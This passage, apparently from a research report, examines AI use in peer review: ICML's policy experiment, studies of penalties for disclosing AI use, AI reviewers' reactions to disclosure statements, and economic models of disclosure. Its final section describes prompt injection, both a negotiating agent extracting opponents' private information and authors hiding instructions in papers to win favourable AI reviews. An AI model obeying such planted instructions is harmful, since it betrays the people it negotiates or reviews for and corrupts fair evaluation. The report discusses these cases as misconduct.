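As an experiment, the organisers randomly picked 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed AI and gave them only reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

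A second comparison used individual reviewers' scores. The organisers randomly assigned one policy or the other to some of the reviewers who had said they would accept either, and 940 papers received reviews from both groups. The average difference in score was 0.002 points.

The permissive policy did change the reviews a little. In the first comparison, they were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Controlling for length halved that difference. Since an earlier experiment found that people give higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text, the ratings are weak evidence that AI helped reviewers write better reviews.

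These results should reassure authors who want a ban, because asking for one doesn't seem to hurt a paper's chances. An author whose reviewers were allowed to use AI also can't plausibly blame a rejection on the policy's average effect.

These results don't show that AI use itself has no effect on scores. The organisers randomised the policy, and people on both sides ignored it or had no use for it. In the comparison between papers, Pangram classed about 59% of reviews as fully human-written under the ban and 37% otherwise, so the ban changed how only about one in five reviews was written. If writing a review with AI raised its score by 0.2 points, changing a fifth of the reviews would move the average by about 0.04, which is within the experiment's margin of error. An effect of half a point per review would very probably have shown up. This calculation is rough, because Pangram can't detect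 a reviewer who only used AI to understand the paper.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for signs of actual use instead. They used word frequencies to estimate which texts had substantial AI help, across over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale, and AI-assisted papers about 0.63 points higher.

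This apparent AI preference for its own writing disappeared when Sharma and colleagues accounted for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When the researchers had an LLM write entire reviews, those reviews barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers who used an LLM were much less lenient than the LLM alone.

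Reviewers who use AI may be busier or more lenient than others, so the study can't prove that the AI raised the scores. But its findings fit ICML's. A quarter of a point on ICLR's scale is about 0.14 points on ICML's, a difference the ICML experiment could easily have missed.

If AI help does make reviewers kinder to weak papers, it harms researchers who submitted better ones, because they compete for the same places. Telling a weak paper's author that a reviewer used AI would do nothing for those researchers. Telling the chairs might, because they can compare scores across thousands of reviews and correct for a consistent difference. ICML's organisers had said they would do this if the two policies produced different scores.

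Authors can still have reasons unrelated to scores for wanting to know whether a reviewer used AI. The chemist's objection to having her catalyst entered into a chatbot would hold even if the reviewer gave her top marks. Other authors want a colleague to read their work. One reviewer told Kim and colleagues that it was only fair to read other people's papers personally, because the reviewer had hoped for the same from others. An experiment on acceptance rates can't settle whether authors are entitled to a personal reading.

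A more specific disclosure could be useful to authors. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could write, for example, that they used an LLM to help check whether Theorem 2 was correct. If the review then called the theorem false, the authors and the area chair would know to check whether the model had misread that part of the paper. This would help them more than learning only that the reviewer had used AI, and the reviewer would remain anonymous.

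Area chairs use AI too. ICML gave them no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used an LLM, mostly to polish their writing or summarize the reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that area chairs' AI-assisted summaries were more likely to recommend acceptance than other summaries with the same reviewer scores. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* holds editors to the same principle of openness as authors and reviewers. A conference whose chairs receive disclosures should at least ask what AI the chairs themselves use.

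### Reviews that AI writes openly

Some conferences have started to provide AI reviews themselves. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI-26, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added AI-generated reviews and discussion summaries to the human reviews. It clearly labeled the AI-generated text, and people still evaluated the papers and made the decisions.

When an AI review is labelled, authors know they are answering a machine, and the area chair can give the review less weight than a specialist's. The organisers also choose the system, so they can set its confidentiality terms and treat every paper the same way, which they can't do when each reviewer picks a chatbot. But authors who know an AI will read their paper may write for it, or even hide instructions to it in the text.

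An official AI review doesn't stop a human reviewer from using a chatbot in private. It may reduce the temptation if tired reviewers feel that the routine checks are already done. But it could make hidden copying easier, because a reviewer who can see the AI's review can reword its criticisms and submit them as an independent opinion. EMNLP avoided this in 2026 by showing its AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviews. The drawback is that the AI's comments come too late to correct a human reviewer's mistake.

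ICML's reviewers and chairs were divided about trying labelled AI reviews. Of the 1,457 who answered, 31.7% wanted them for authors who ask for them, 22.2% wanted them for every paper, 29.9% opposed them, and the rest were unsure. The optional version fits the consent argument better, since authors who don't want an AI to read their work can decline.

In 2026, NeurIPS built an LLM into its reviewing website for an experiment. Only reviewers who volunteered took part, and only with papers whose authors had agreed. For each paper, the organisers randomly assigned the reviewer to work without the LLM, to use it freely or to use it with structured guidance. The area chairs who assessed the reviews weren't told which group each review came from. Because the website recorded every exchange with the model, the researchers can compare what reviewers asked it with what they wrote, instead of inferring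 AI use from a policy or a detector. They may still miss reviewers' use of chatbots outside the website.

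## Does admitting AI use hurt the person who admits it?

An author who honestly fills in ICLR's section on AI use may worry that a reviewer will mark the paper down as a result. A disclosure penalty occurs when people judge the same work or person more harshly only because the person said they used AI. Most experiments on people's reactions have found such a penalty. Its size depends on who is judging, what the AI did, and what the judge would have assumed without the disclosure.

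### Trust in people who admit it

The broadest evidence comes from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors, hiring managers and legal analysts. The two researchers describe the results in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

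According to the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. The journal OBHDP (2025), which published the experiments, reports in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A lawyer therefore can't assume that readers will excuse a certificate disclosing AI use just because a judge required it.

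Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Admitting it is therefore safer than being caught. But people whose AI use is never discovered avoid both losses of trust, which gives them a reason to hide it.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group, about 15% lower than the 2.81 in the second. The first group also thought he worked in a less typical way, was less committed to his job and was less authentic.

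Schilke and Reimann think that unusual behaviour first catches people's attention and then makes them doubt the person's effort and sincerity. They acknowledge that the experiment can't establish that order. People also expect a manager to write a dismissal letter with care, so the result may not carry over to a routine business letter.

### Competence, effort and hiring

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people on how workers who use AI are judged, whether or not those workers had volunteered the fact. In one experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help from another source or no help at all (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

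Another experiment tested whether such opinions affect hiring. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often tended to prefer daily users. The managers expected their own pay to depend on how well the chosen candidate performed, so they probably believed in their choices, but the two groups can't both have been right about who was better at the same task.

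The penalty also depended on the job. In the last experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. They judged AI users a worse fit for the manual tasks but a slightly better fit for the digital ones.

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters compared pairs of CVs, and listing AI skills helped candidates, especially with recruiters who used AI more themselves. But the same candidates could still be hurt by saying that AI wrote their cover letter, because they would be giving up credit for an ability rather than claiming one.

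Even people who work with technology may think less of a colleague who used AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. Those who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

### How AI reviewers react to an author's statement

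Software increasingly reads these statements too. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section on AI use. One version said the authors had used no AI. Others said AI had helped with writing, code or research. Another said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version said AI had done everything, including developing the ideas.

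Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Leysen and colleagues sometimes asked the language models for ratings alone and sometimes for a written review followed by ratings. To save money, they didn't test Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon on the statements about code and research help.

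No reviewer gave significantly lower ratings for admitted AI help with writing, code or research than for no AI use. Admitting such help could still lower ratings slightly, but an average loss of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Admitting greater AI involvement did lower some ratings, as the table shows for reviewers that gave only ratings.

| AI reviewer | Writing help | AI research agent | AI did everything |
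|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

The penalty for using a research agent was statistically significant for Jev, Sonnet and Argon, and the penalty for papers that AI had supposedly produced alone was significant for every reviewer. Some penalties were much smaller when reviewers wrote a review first, and Flash's fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. When the statement named ChatGPT as the agent, Haiku and Flash also gave significantly lower ratings than they did for no AI. Requiring people to name their tool could therefore increase the penalty.

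A small penalty can still keep a paper out of a conference. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer rated every paper and the top 27.4% were accepted, matching ICLR's acceptance rate for 2026. They then added the research-agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, while every other paper kept a statement that no AI had been used. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even without the change, because the reviewers are inconsistent. When reviewers gave ratings alone, the research-agent statement led to the rejection of a further 18 in every 100 accepted papers with Sonnet as the reviewer, 16 with Argon and 13 with Jev.

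Jev's figure rose to 77 if the conference ranked papers by the probability-weighted average of its possible ratings. That average can take many more values than the six ratings on the form, so even a small drop moves a paper below many others with similar averages.

Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, so these figures don't predict how many authors would lose out. The experiment also used only one wording for each level of AI use. Among the statements that reported AI use, only the one saying AI did everything didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of its effect. Still, the research-agent result matters for real authors, because 24 of the 160 genuine statements that Leysen and colleagues read described AI doing research work largely on its own.

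Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest evidence they cite is from Sharma and colleagues, who found that human reviewers rated weak papers lower when they contained detected AI text, but didn't do the same for strong papers. Because this comparison was between different papers, the lower ratings may reflect the writing or the research rather than a dislike of AI.

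### When knowing about AI helped

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite. The researchers showed 69 people with machine learning expertise abstracts of research papers. The papers' authors had written some of the abstracts, a language model had edited others, and the model had written the rest from the full papers. About half of the participants knew which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would produce.

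Participants rated their trust in each abstract and the research behind it on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was higher among those who knew how it had been written:

| Kind of abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Wholly AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust in human-written, AI-edited and wholly AI-written abstracts. But trust in the wholly AI-written abstracts hardly changed, and trust in human-written abstracts rose about as much as trust in AI-edited ones. Readers who knew how the abstracts were written trusted the wholly AI-written ones least, while readers who had to guess trusted them most on average. Disclosure therefore left people who let AI write the whole abstract worse off relative to human authors.

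AI editing fared much better. When participants saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% of those who knew the source preferred the AI-edited one, while those who didn't know showed no significant preference. This is good evidence that some expert readers don't mind AI editing. The trust figures are less certain because the sample was small and the paper's significance levels show whether each average differed from neutral, not whether knowing the source changed it.

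### Why the experiments disagree

One explanation is the audience. All of Akpinar's participants had used language models, and 39% belonged to a group that liked the technology and strongly favoured disclosure. Such readers may take an admission as a sign of integrity. The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the bias disappeared among frequent AI users in the hiring experiments by Reif and colleagues. But in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, even frequent AI users lost trust in people who admitted using AI, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

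The harm from admitting AI use also depends on the task. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people judge the writers of six kinds of message. Disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and the losses were largest for social and personal writing. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that using AI to write code or organise schedules attracted far less criticism than using it for social tasks. Creative writing also seems to carry a lasting penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, tried several remedies drawn from earlier research, and the penalty persisted.

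A technical abstract has little personal content, which may be why AI editing didn't hurt it. If so, a party apologising for a broken contract has more to lose from admitting AI help than one sending a table of unpaid invoices.

People also react differently depending on whether they are judging a person or a text. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in the person, while Akpinar's participants and Leysen's AI reviewers assessed the work. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers thought writers had less ownership of an article even when AI had only edited it, so a reader can like an edited text and still give its author less credit.

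In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people read the same human-written news article, with or without a line saying that AI tools had assisted. They rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and their willingness to share it. The line lowered these ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. It didn't say what the AI had done, so some readers may have imagined that it wrote most of the article. Leysen's statements about writing help, by contrast, said that AI had helped only with grammar and polishing.

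The experiments also differ in what participants believed when they were told nothing about AI. Those who saw only a loading symbol had little reason to doubt that the managing director wrote his own letter, so learning that ChatGPT was involved could only lower their opinion. Akpinar's uninformed readers knew that AI might be involved and had to look for signs of it. Their comments suggest that this distracted them from the research. Disclosure removed the need to guess, which could explain why even human-written abstracts benefited from it.

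*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a related finding called the "Replicant Effect". People distrust AI-written texts when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. Authors who wrote everything themselves can then come under suspicion too. Suspicion doesn't explain all the results, though, because Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when evaluators already knew about the AI. The conflict most likely comes from a combination of a technical task, a sympathetic audience and a comparison with forced guessing.

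### Do some people pay more?

Acar and colleagues found that women and older workers were penalised more for using AI, but the other experiments don't confirm this. Cheong and colleagues varied the supposed author's race and gender and found no significant difference in how much people penalised AI use. Reif and colleagues varied age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions and found a penalty regardless of these traits. Acar's participants were engineers judging another engineer's competence, so stereotypes about who can program may have mattered more than they would in judging a news article. This is a guess, but it would be a good reason to test disclosure separately in each profession.

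Two AI models that Cheong and colleagues tested behaved differently from people. When the article didn't mention AI, GPT-4o-mini rated it higher if the author appeared to be Black, and Qwen2.5 rated it higher if the author appeared to be a woman. Both preferences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help. The favoured authors therefore lost more by disclosing, although they lost an advantage they shouldn't have had.

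People writing in a second language also risk losing credit for AI use when they used none. One of Akpinar's readers thought that a human-written abstract came from someone who wasn't a native English speaker, then decided that an LLM might have written it. These writers could benefit from stating that AI only translated the text, or played no part in it, if readers believe them.

Reputation may protect some people. Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker when evaluators know the person or have more information, since her participants were giving first impressions of strangers. Job applicants and self-represented litigants are usually strangers to the people judging them, unlike a lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years.

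### Prejudice or a reasonable inference?

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) points out that AI makes it harder to know how much credit a person deserves for a result. Employers on Freelancer.com found this with cover letters. An honest applicant can lose a lot because of this uncertainty, even if the employer has no prejudice.

Suppose half of the applicants for a writing job are strong writers. Working alone, 80% of the strong writers and 20% of the weak ones produce a good letter. An employer who reads a good letter and knows the applicant wrote it alone can infer an 80% chance that the applicant is a strong writer. Now suppose that with a chatbot, 95% of both groups produce a good letter. A good letter is then no evidence of ability, so the chance goes back to 50%. This loss of evidence alone makes an applicant who admits using the chatbot seem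 30 percentage points less likely to be a strong writer.

The loss shrinks once employers expect AI use. If half of each group use a chatbot and nobody mentions it, a good letter puts the chance at about 60%, so admitting AI use lowers it by only ten points. If the employer assumes that everyone uses one, admitting it doesn't lower the chance at all. Schilke and Reimann also expect the penalty to weaken as AI use comes to seem normal. Denmark, where AI use is already widespread, would be a good place to test this, but *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the experiments it reviewed used American, Dutch and British samples.

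Some of the penalties go beyond this kind of inference. An employer who puts the chatbot user's chance below 50% is assuming that weak writers use AI more, which may or may not be true. In Reif's experiment, employees who used AI scored lower than colleagues who had help from another source, so needing help can't have been the only reason. A reader can also judge the writing directly, without knowing who produced it.

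The facts in a text are harder to check, so a warning about AI could reasonably make readers more cautious, but it may not help them judge those facts more accurately. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that labelling science texts as AI-generated made correct information seem less credible.

Leysen and colleagues call the AI reviewers' penalty a bias because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. They compare it to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. The comparison is fair for anything the reviewer can verify. But reviewers often can't tell from a paper whether an experiment ran as described, and an author who let an agent run it may not know either. Some extra doubt would be reasonable if agents make more hidden mistakes than students do, but Leysen and colleagues didn't measure that.

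The penalty supports a duty to disclose when it reflects a reasonable inference about something the evaluator has to judge, as with the copywriter's writing sample. If it comes from prejudice, or concerns something the evaluator shouldn't be judging, that is a reason to keep the statement from the evaluator.

A disclosure of AI use can go to someone other than the evaluator. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require one but not show it to an AI reviewer that rates papers. Courts can't do this as easily, because the judge who receives an AI certificate often also decides whom to believe. If a self-represented litigant admits that a chatbot drafted her brief, the judge has good reason to check its citations but no reason to doubt her account of what her landlord told her.

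## How does a disclosure rule change the way people compete?

People who expect admitting AI use to hurt them have a reason to keep quiet. Readers know this, so they may wonder whether anyone who keeps quiet used AI. Economists studied the same problem long before chatbots, mostly for companies deciding whether to publish bad results, and their models help predict who will obey a disclosure rule.

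### Why silence can give people away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people may reveal information even when no rule makes them do so. Suppose an employer faces equal numbers of three kinds of applicant, worth 90, 60 and 30, and pays each applicant what it believes they are worth. Every applicant can prove their worth for free. If nobody did, the employer would pay everyone the average, 60. The best applicants would rather have 90, so they prove their worth. The employer then knows that the silent applicants are worth 60 or 30, and pays them 45. The middle applicants would rather have 60, so they prove their worth too, and only the weakest stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

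A disclosure rule would be unnecessary if applicants who wrote their own letters could prove it, because employers would then assume that the others had used a chatbot. Voluntary disclosure works this way in the models in Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, where an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit guarantees that whatever a company discloses is true. But a job applicant has no auditor, and a liar can write "I used no AI" as easily as anyone else.

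Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith also explains, includes people who have nothing to reveal and can't prove it. Suppose half the applicants of each kind have no proof of their worth. Those worth 90 or 60 who do have proof still show it. But the silent group now includes many good applicants, so the employer values each silent applicant at the group's average, 52.5. An applicant who could prove a worth of 30 therefore does better by hiding the proof. In the same way, AI users can hide among people who used no AI but can't prove it.

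Proof can also cost too much, a point Robert Verrecchia added to the argument in 1983. Suppose all the applicants can prove their worth, but only by paying 20. The best still pay and end up with 70. The middle applicants would be left with 40, so they stay silent and get 45. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that the reader then can't tell whether silence hides bad news or good news that wasn't worth the cost of revealing. A writer could show that she worked alone by filming herself all afternoon, but few people would do that for one cover letter.

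Readers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Senders mostly revealed it when it was favourable. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Employers rarely get such feedback about AI, because they seldom learn which letters a chatbot wrote. The uninformed partners in the games run by Dvorak and colleagues made a similar mistake by behaving as if they faced a person.

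Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that disclosing nothing is the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. For example, the hiring managers studied by Reif and colleagues tended to prefer candidates whose AI habits matched their own, so a candidate who doesn't know the manager's habits takes a risk by saying anything about AI use.

### A rule makes silence more valuable

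*No news is good news* models managers who may face a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. When investors expect companies to reveal bad news, they reward the ones that say nothing. A company with bad news can imitate that silence more easily than it can imitate a good result. A rule requiring people to disclose AI use has the same effect. In the Northern District of Texas, for example, a party who files a brief without a disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared using AI.

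The writing job from the discussion of the disclosure penalty shows how large the reward can be. There, half of the applicants used a chatbot, which made strong and weak writers equally likely to produce a good letter. An employer who reads a good letter and knows how many users obey the rule would estimate the chance that its author is a strong writer as follows:

| AI users who disclose | If the applicant is silent | If the applicant admits AI use | Loss from admitting it |
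|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| half | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| almost all | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The more people comply with a disclosure rule, the more someone gains by hiding their AI use. Compliance can therefore fall after a good start unless hiding AI use is risky.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a person who admits using AI loses c, while a person who hides it is found out with probability p and then loses S. The average loss from hiding it is pS. A person who cares only about these losses will be honest only when pS is greater than c, which means p must be greater than c/S. If c is 5, the chance of discovery must be above 10% when S is 50, and above 62.5% when S is 8.

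The penalty for hiding AI use, S, is large for a lawyer, who risks a fine and perhaps the loss of their licence. It can be very small for a job applicant. If an employer rejects everyone who admits using AI, threatening to reject those caught hiding it does nothing to encourage honesty, because honest users are rejected anyway.

Very harsh penalties can produce false confessions as well as honest ones. A rule-maker who can't catch more people may still want to raise the penalty, because with S at 500, a chance of discovery just above 1% would be enough. But detection methods also accuse innocent people. If a method wrongly flags 2% of those who used no AI, and they can't clear their names, each of them loses 10 on average by telling the truth and could lose only 5 by falsely admitting AI use. With S at 50, they would lose only 1 on average by telling the truth.

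Lowering c avoids this problem. A conference could do that by sending authors' statements to the programme chairs and not to the reviewers.

Leniency towards late confessions, like the judge's in *Barteca*, encourages people to own up after a mistake, but it also reduces what they risk by saying nothing until someone finds it.

### When only cautious people comply

Some people disclose AI use even when hiding it would benefit them, because they think concealment is wrong or overestimate the risk of being caught. If two equally good applicants use the same chatbot and only one discloses it, the honest one is penalized. The other gains from the disclosure rule, because saying nothing now suggests unaided work. People who worked without AI lose too, because hidden AI use makes their silence weaker evidence of unaided work. Honest applicants who notice this may stop disclosing.

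Without a clear rule, freelancers and their clients can have different expectations about disclosing AI use. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39% of workers said they would disclose it only if a client asked, and 7% said they would avoid disclosing it. About 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer the information, but only 9% of workers said they would. Clients could narrow this gap by asking, but even those who discussed AI before hiring were usually vague about whether they approved of it.

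Authors can also disclose their AI use without giving much detail. Researchers and editors in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure as an honour system because nobody can verify the statements. Several preferred to describe their AI use in general terms because they worried about how readers would react, and one planned to "keep it high level".

Understating AI use may be the most tempting way to break a disclosure rule. Leysen and colleagues ask whether disclosure policies reward honesty or under-reporting, and their results suggest that heavy users gain by under-reporting. An author could avoid the penalty for using a research agent by describing it as help with code, and software that looks for AI-written prose would not detect the false description.

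*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models these choices mathematically for platforms such as YouTube. In the model, creators can avoid AI, label it or hide it. Viewers value labelled content less, by an amount that varies with the creator's field, and they lose further trust in creators whom the platform catches hiding AI. The platform can also penalise those creators.

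In the model's illustrations, the platform's software classifies content correctly 60% of the time, and getting caught takes a further 20% off the content's value to viewers. If AI content is as good as human content and there is no added penalty, the formula implies that creators do better by labelling AI content than by hiding its origin only if viewers value labelled content at more than about 77% of its unlabelled value. A penalty worth a fifth of the content's value lowers that figure to 54%. When all three choices occur, creators whose viewers most dislike AI avoid it, those with the most tolerant viewers label it, and those in between hide it.

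As AI content gets better, the platform earns most by moving from a high penalty to a moderate one and eventually to none. It prefers a disclosure rule to detection alone only when AI is moderately good and saves creators a moderate amount of work. The rule always makes more AI use visible, but it reduces creators' total profits. These results depend on the platform wanting to maximise its commission. A court has other aims, and wouldn't drop its penalties just because AI briefs had become more enjoyable to read. Wu and colleagues also assume that wrongly accused creators can clear their names at no cost, so false confessions aren't a danger in their model.

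### Do people disclose more readily in a team?

A statement that "we used AI" doesn't reveal which author used it. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) models how this affects a team's decision whether to disclose. In the model, each author feels the full discomfort of staying silent, but the team shares the stigma of disclosing.

Suppose readers think there is a one-in-four chance that a paper with no disclosure used AI. If a lone author discloses, the chance readers assign to her having used it rises from one in four to certainty. If a team of three discloses and only one of them used AI, the chance for each author rises only from one in twelve to one in three. Suppose also that authors lose reputation in proportion to this chance, up to 12 units at certainty. Disclosing then means a further loss of 9 units for the lone author and 3 for each member of the team. Authors who would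 accept a loss of 5 to avoid hiding something would disclose as a team but not alone. A rule that made teams name the person who used AI would remove this protection.

The evidence for the model is weak. Fourie collected 56,585 economics working papers from 24 series, such as those of central banks and universities. Among the papers from July to October 2026 that could be assessed, about one in five disclosed AI use. The model predicts more disclosure by larger teams, but in the raw data, disclosure was more common in single-author papers. When Fourie compared papers by the same researcher, team size made no significant difference. One possible reason is that a larger team is more likely to include someone who objects to disclosing.

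The data are too limited to settle the question. The comparison by team size included only 544 papers with AI disclosures, and the useful variation was equivalent to about 3.3 equally informative series. Papers without a disclosure may also have involved AI. Fourie proposes an experiment that keeps the AI-assisted work the same and varies whether the disclosure names the person who used AI or is made on behalf of the team.

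### Does knowing a rival's strength make people try harder?

Competitors can also learn from disclosure how strong their rivals are. In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If two sides compete for a $100 prize and a unit of effort costs each of them $1, each does best by putting in 25 units.

Now suppose AI halves one side's costs. An opponent who knows this cuts back to about 22 units, while the AI user puts in 44. An opponent who doesn't know still puts in 25, and the AI user puts in about 46. Disclosure therefore lowers total effort from about 71 units to 67. It also leaves both sides slightly better off, because the opponent spends less on a contest it will probably lose. The AI user's average gain rises from about $42 to $44, and the opponent's rises from about $10 to $11.

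Revealing that a rival has no AI can instead make an opponent try harder. An opponent who wrongly expects to face an AI user puts in 22 units of effort, and raises this to 25 on learning that the sides are equal. In this model, people try harder when they learn that a contest is close and less hard when they learn that it is one-sided.

An organiser who wants to maximise effort has to consider what contestants already believe. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) describes a model by Zhang and Zhou in which the organiser can make contestants reveal private information. If each contestant places one of two possible values on winning, the organiser gets the most effort by revealing either everything or nothing. The result could apply to AI use that lowers a contestant's costs, because halving those costs has the same effect on effort as doubling the value of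 the prize.

Showing people how much work their rivals have already done is different from showing them how able those rivals are. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), each additional disclosure of earlier effort generally increases total effort, except in the simple two-player contest. People who move early work harder to discourage those who come later. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) points out that this extra effort makes contestants as a group worse off when the prize is fixed. A judge may benefit if both sides write better briefs, but if sixty freelancers spend longer on their proposals for one job, still only one of them gets it.

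These models assume that AI makes its user stronger and that everyone calculates well. In Bahmani's negotiation experiments, hearing that an opponent had trained with AI made no overall difference to people's scores. In a lawsuit, disclosing AI use might make an opponent work harder, if it suggests that the brief contains invented cases.

### How notice changes what people show

Employers' notices also affect applicants' behaviour. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who learned that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor, mainly because they believed AI values analytical traits.

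In one of the studies, people rated how they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average score for analytical thinking was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI. The notice about AI therefore changed how people described themselves more than expecting a human did. In another study, people ranked their own strengths to earn a place in a research pool, and again put analytical ones higher when they expected an algorithm to judge them.

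This could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Goergen and colleagues chose that threshold as an example. The 27% probably overstates the effect of the notice alone, because some people would cross the threshold just by answering the same questions on another day.

Keeping the AI secret wouldn't stop applicants from adjusting their behaviour, because they guess that it is being used. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test without being told who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

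Employers might reduce this effect by explaining which qualities their software assesses, though applicants might then exaggerate those qualities instead. Participants who had to consider why their belief about the algorithm might be wrong presented themselves much as they did to a human. Those who had to think of reasons why it might value intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human did. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

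People may also become less polite when they learn that they face a machine, which could make a deal less likely. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Friendlier agents reached agreement more often. They claimed less in the deals they reached, but still earned more overall in negotiations with several issues to trade. The agents bargained with one another, so the result may not fully apply to people.

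### Manipulating the other side's AI

Knowing that a counterpart uses AI also gives people a chance to manipulate that AI. A language model may follow instructions in the other side's messages when it should only read them. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that one of the agents that won the most value for itself in the competition exploited this weakness to try to get private information from its opponents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time, so the result doesn't show how often the same attempt would work now.

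Authors have tried something similar on reviewers. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers that told AI tools to review them favourably. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. ICML's organisers called it misconduct whether or not reviewers were allowed to use AI, comparing it to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. The text that ICML itself hid in 2026 was meant to expose reviewers who broke the ban, not to get a paper a better score.

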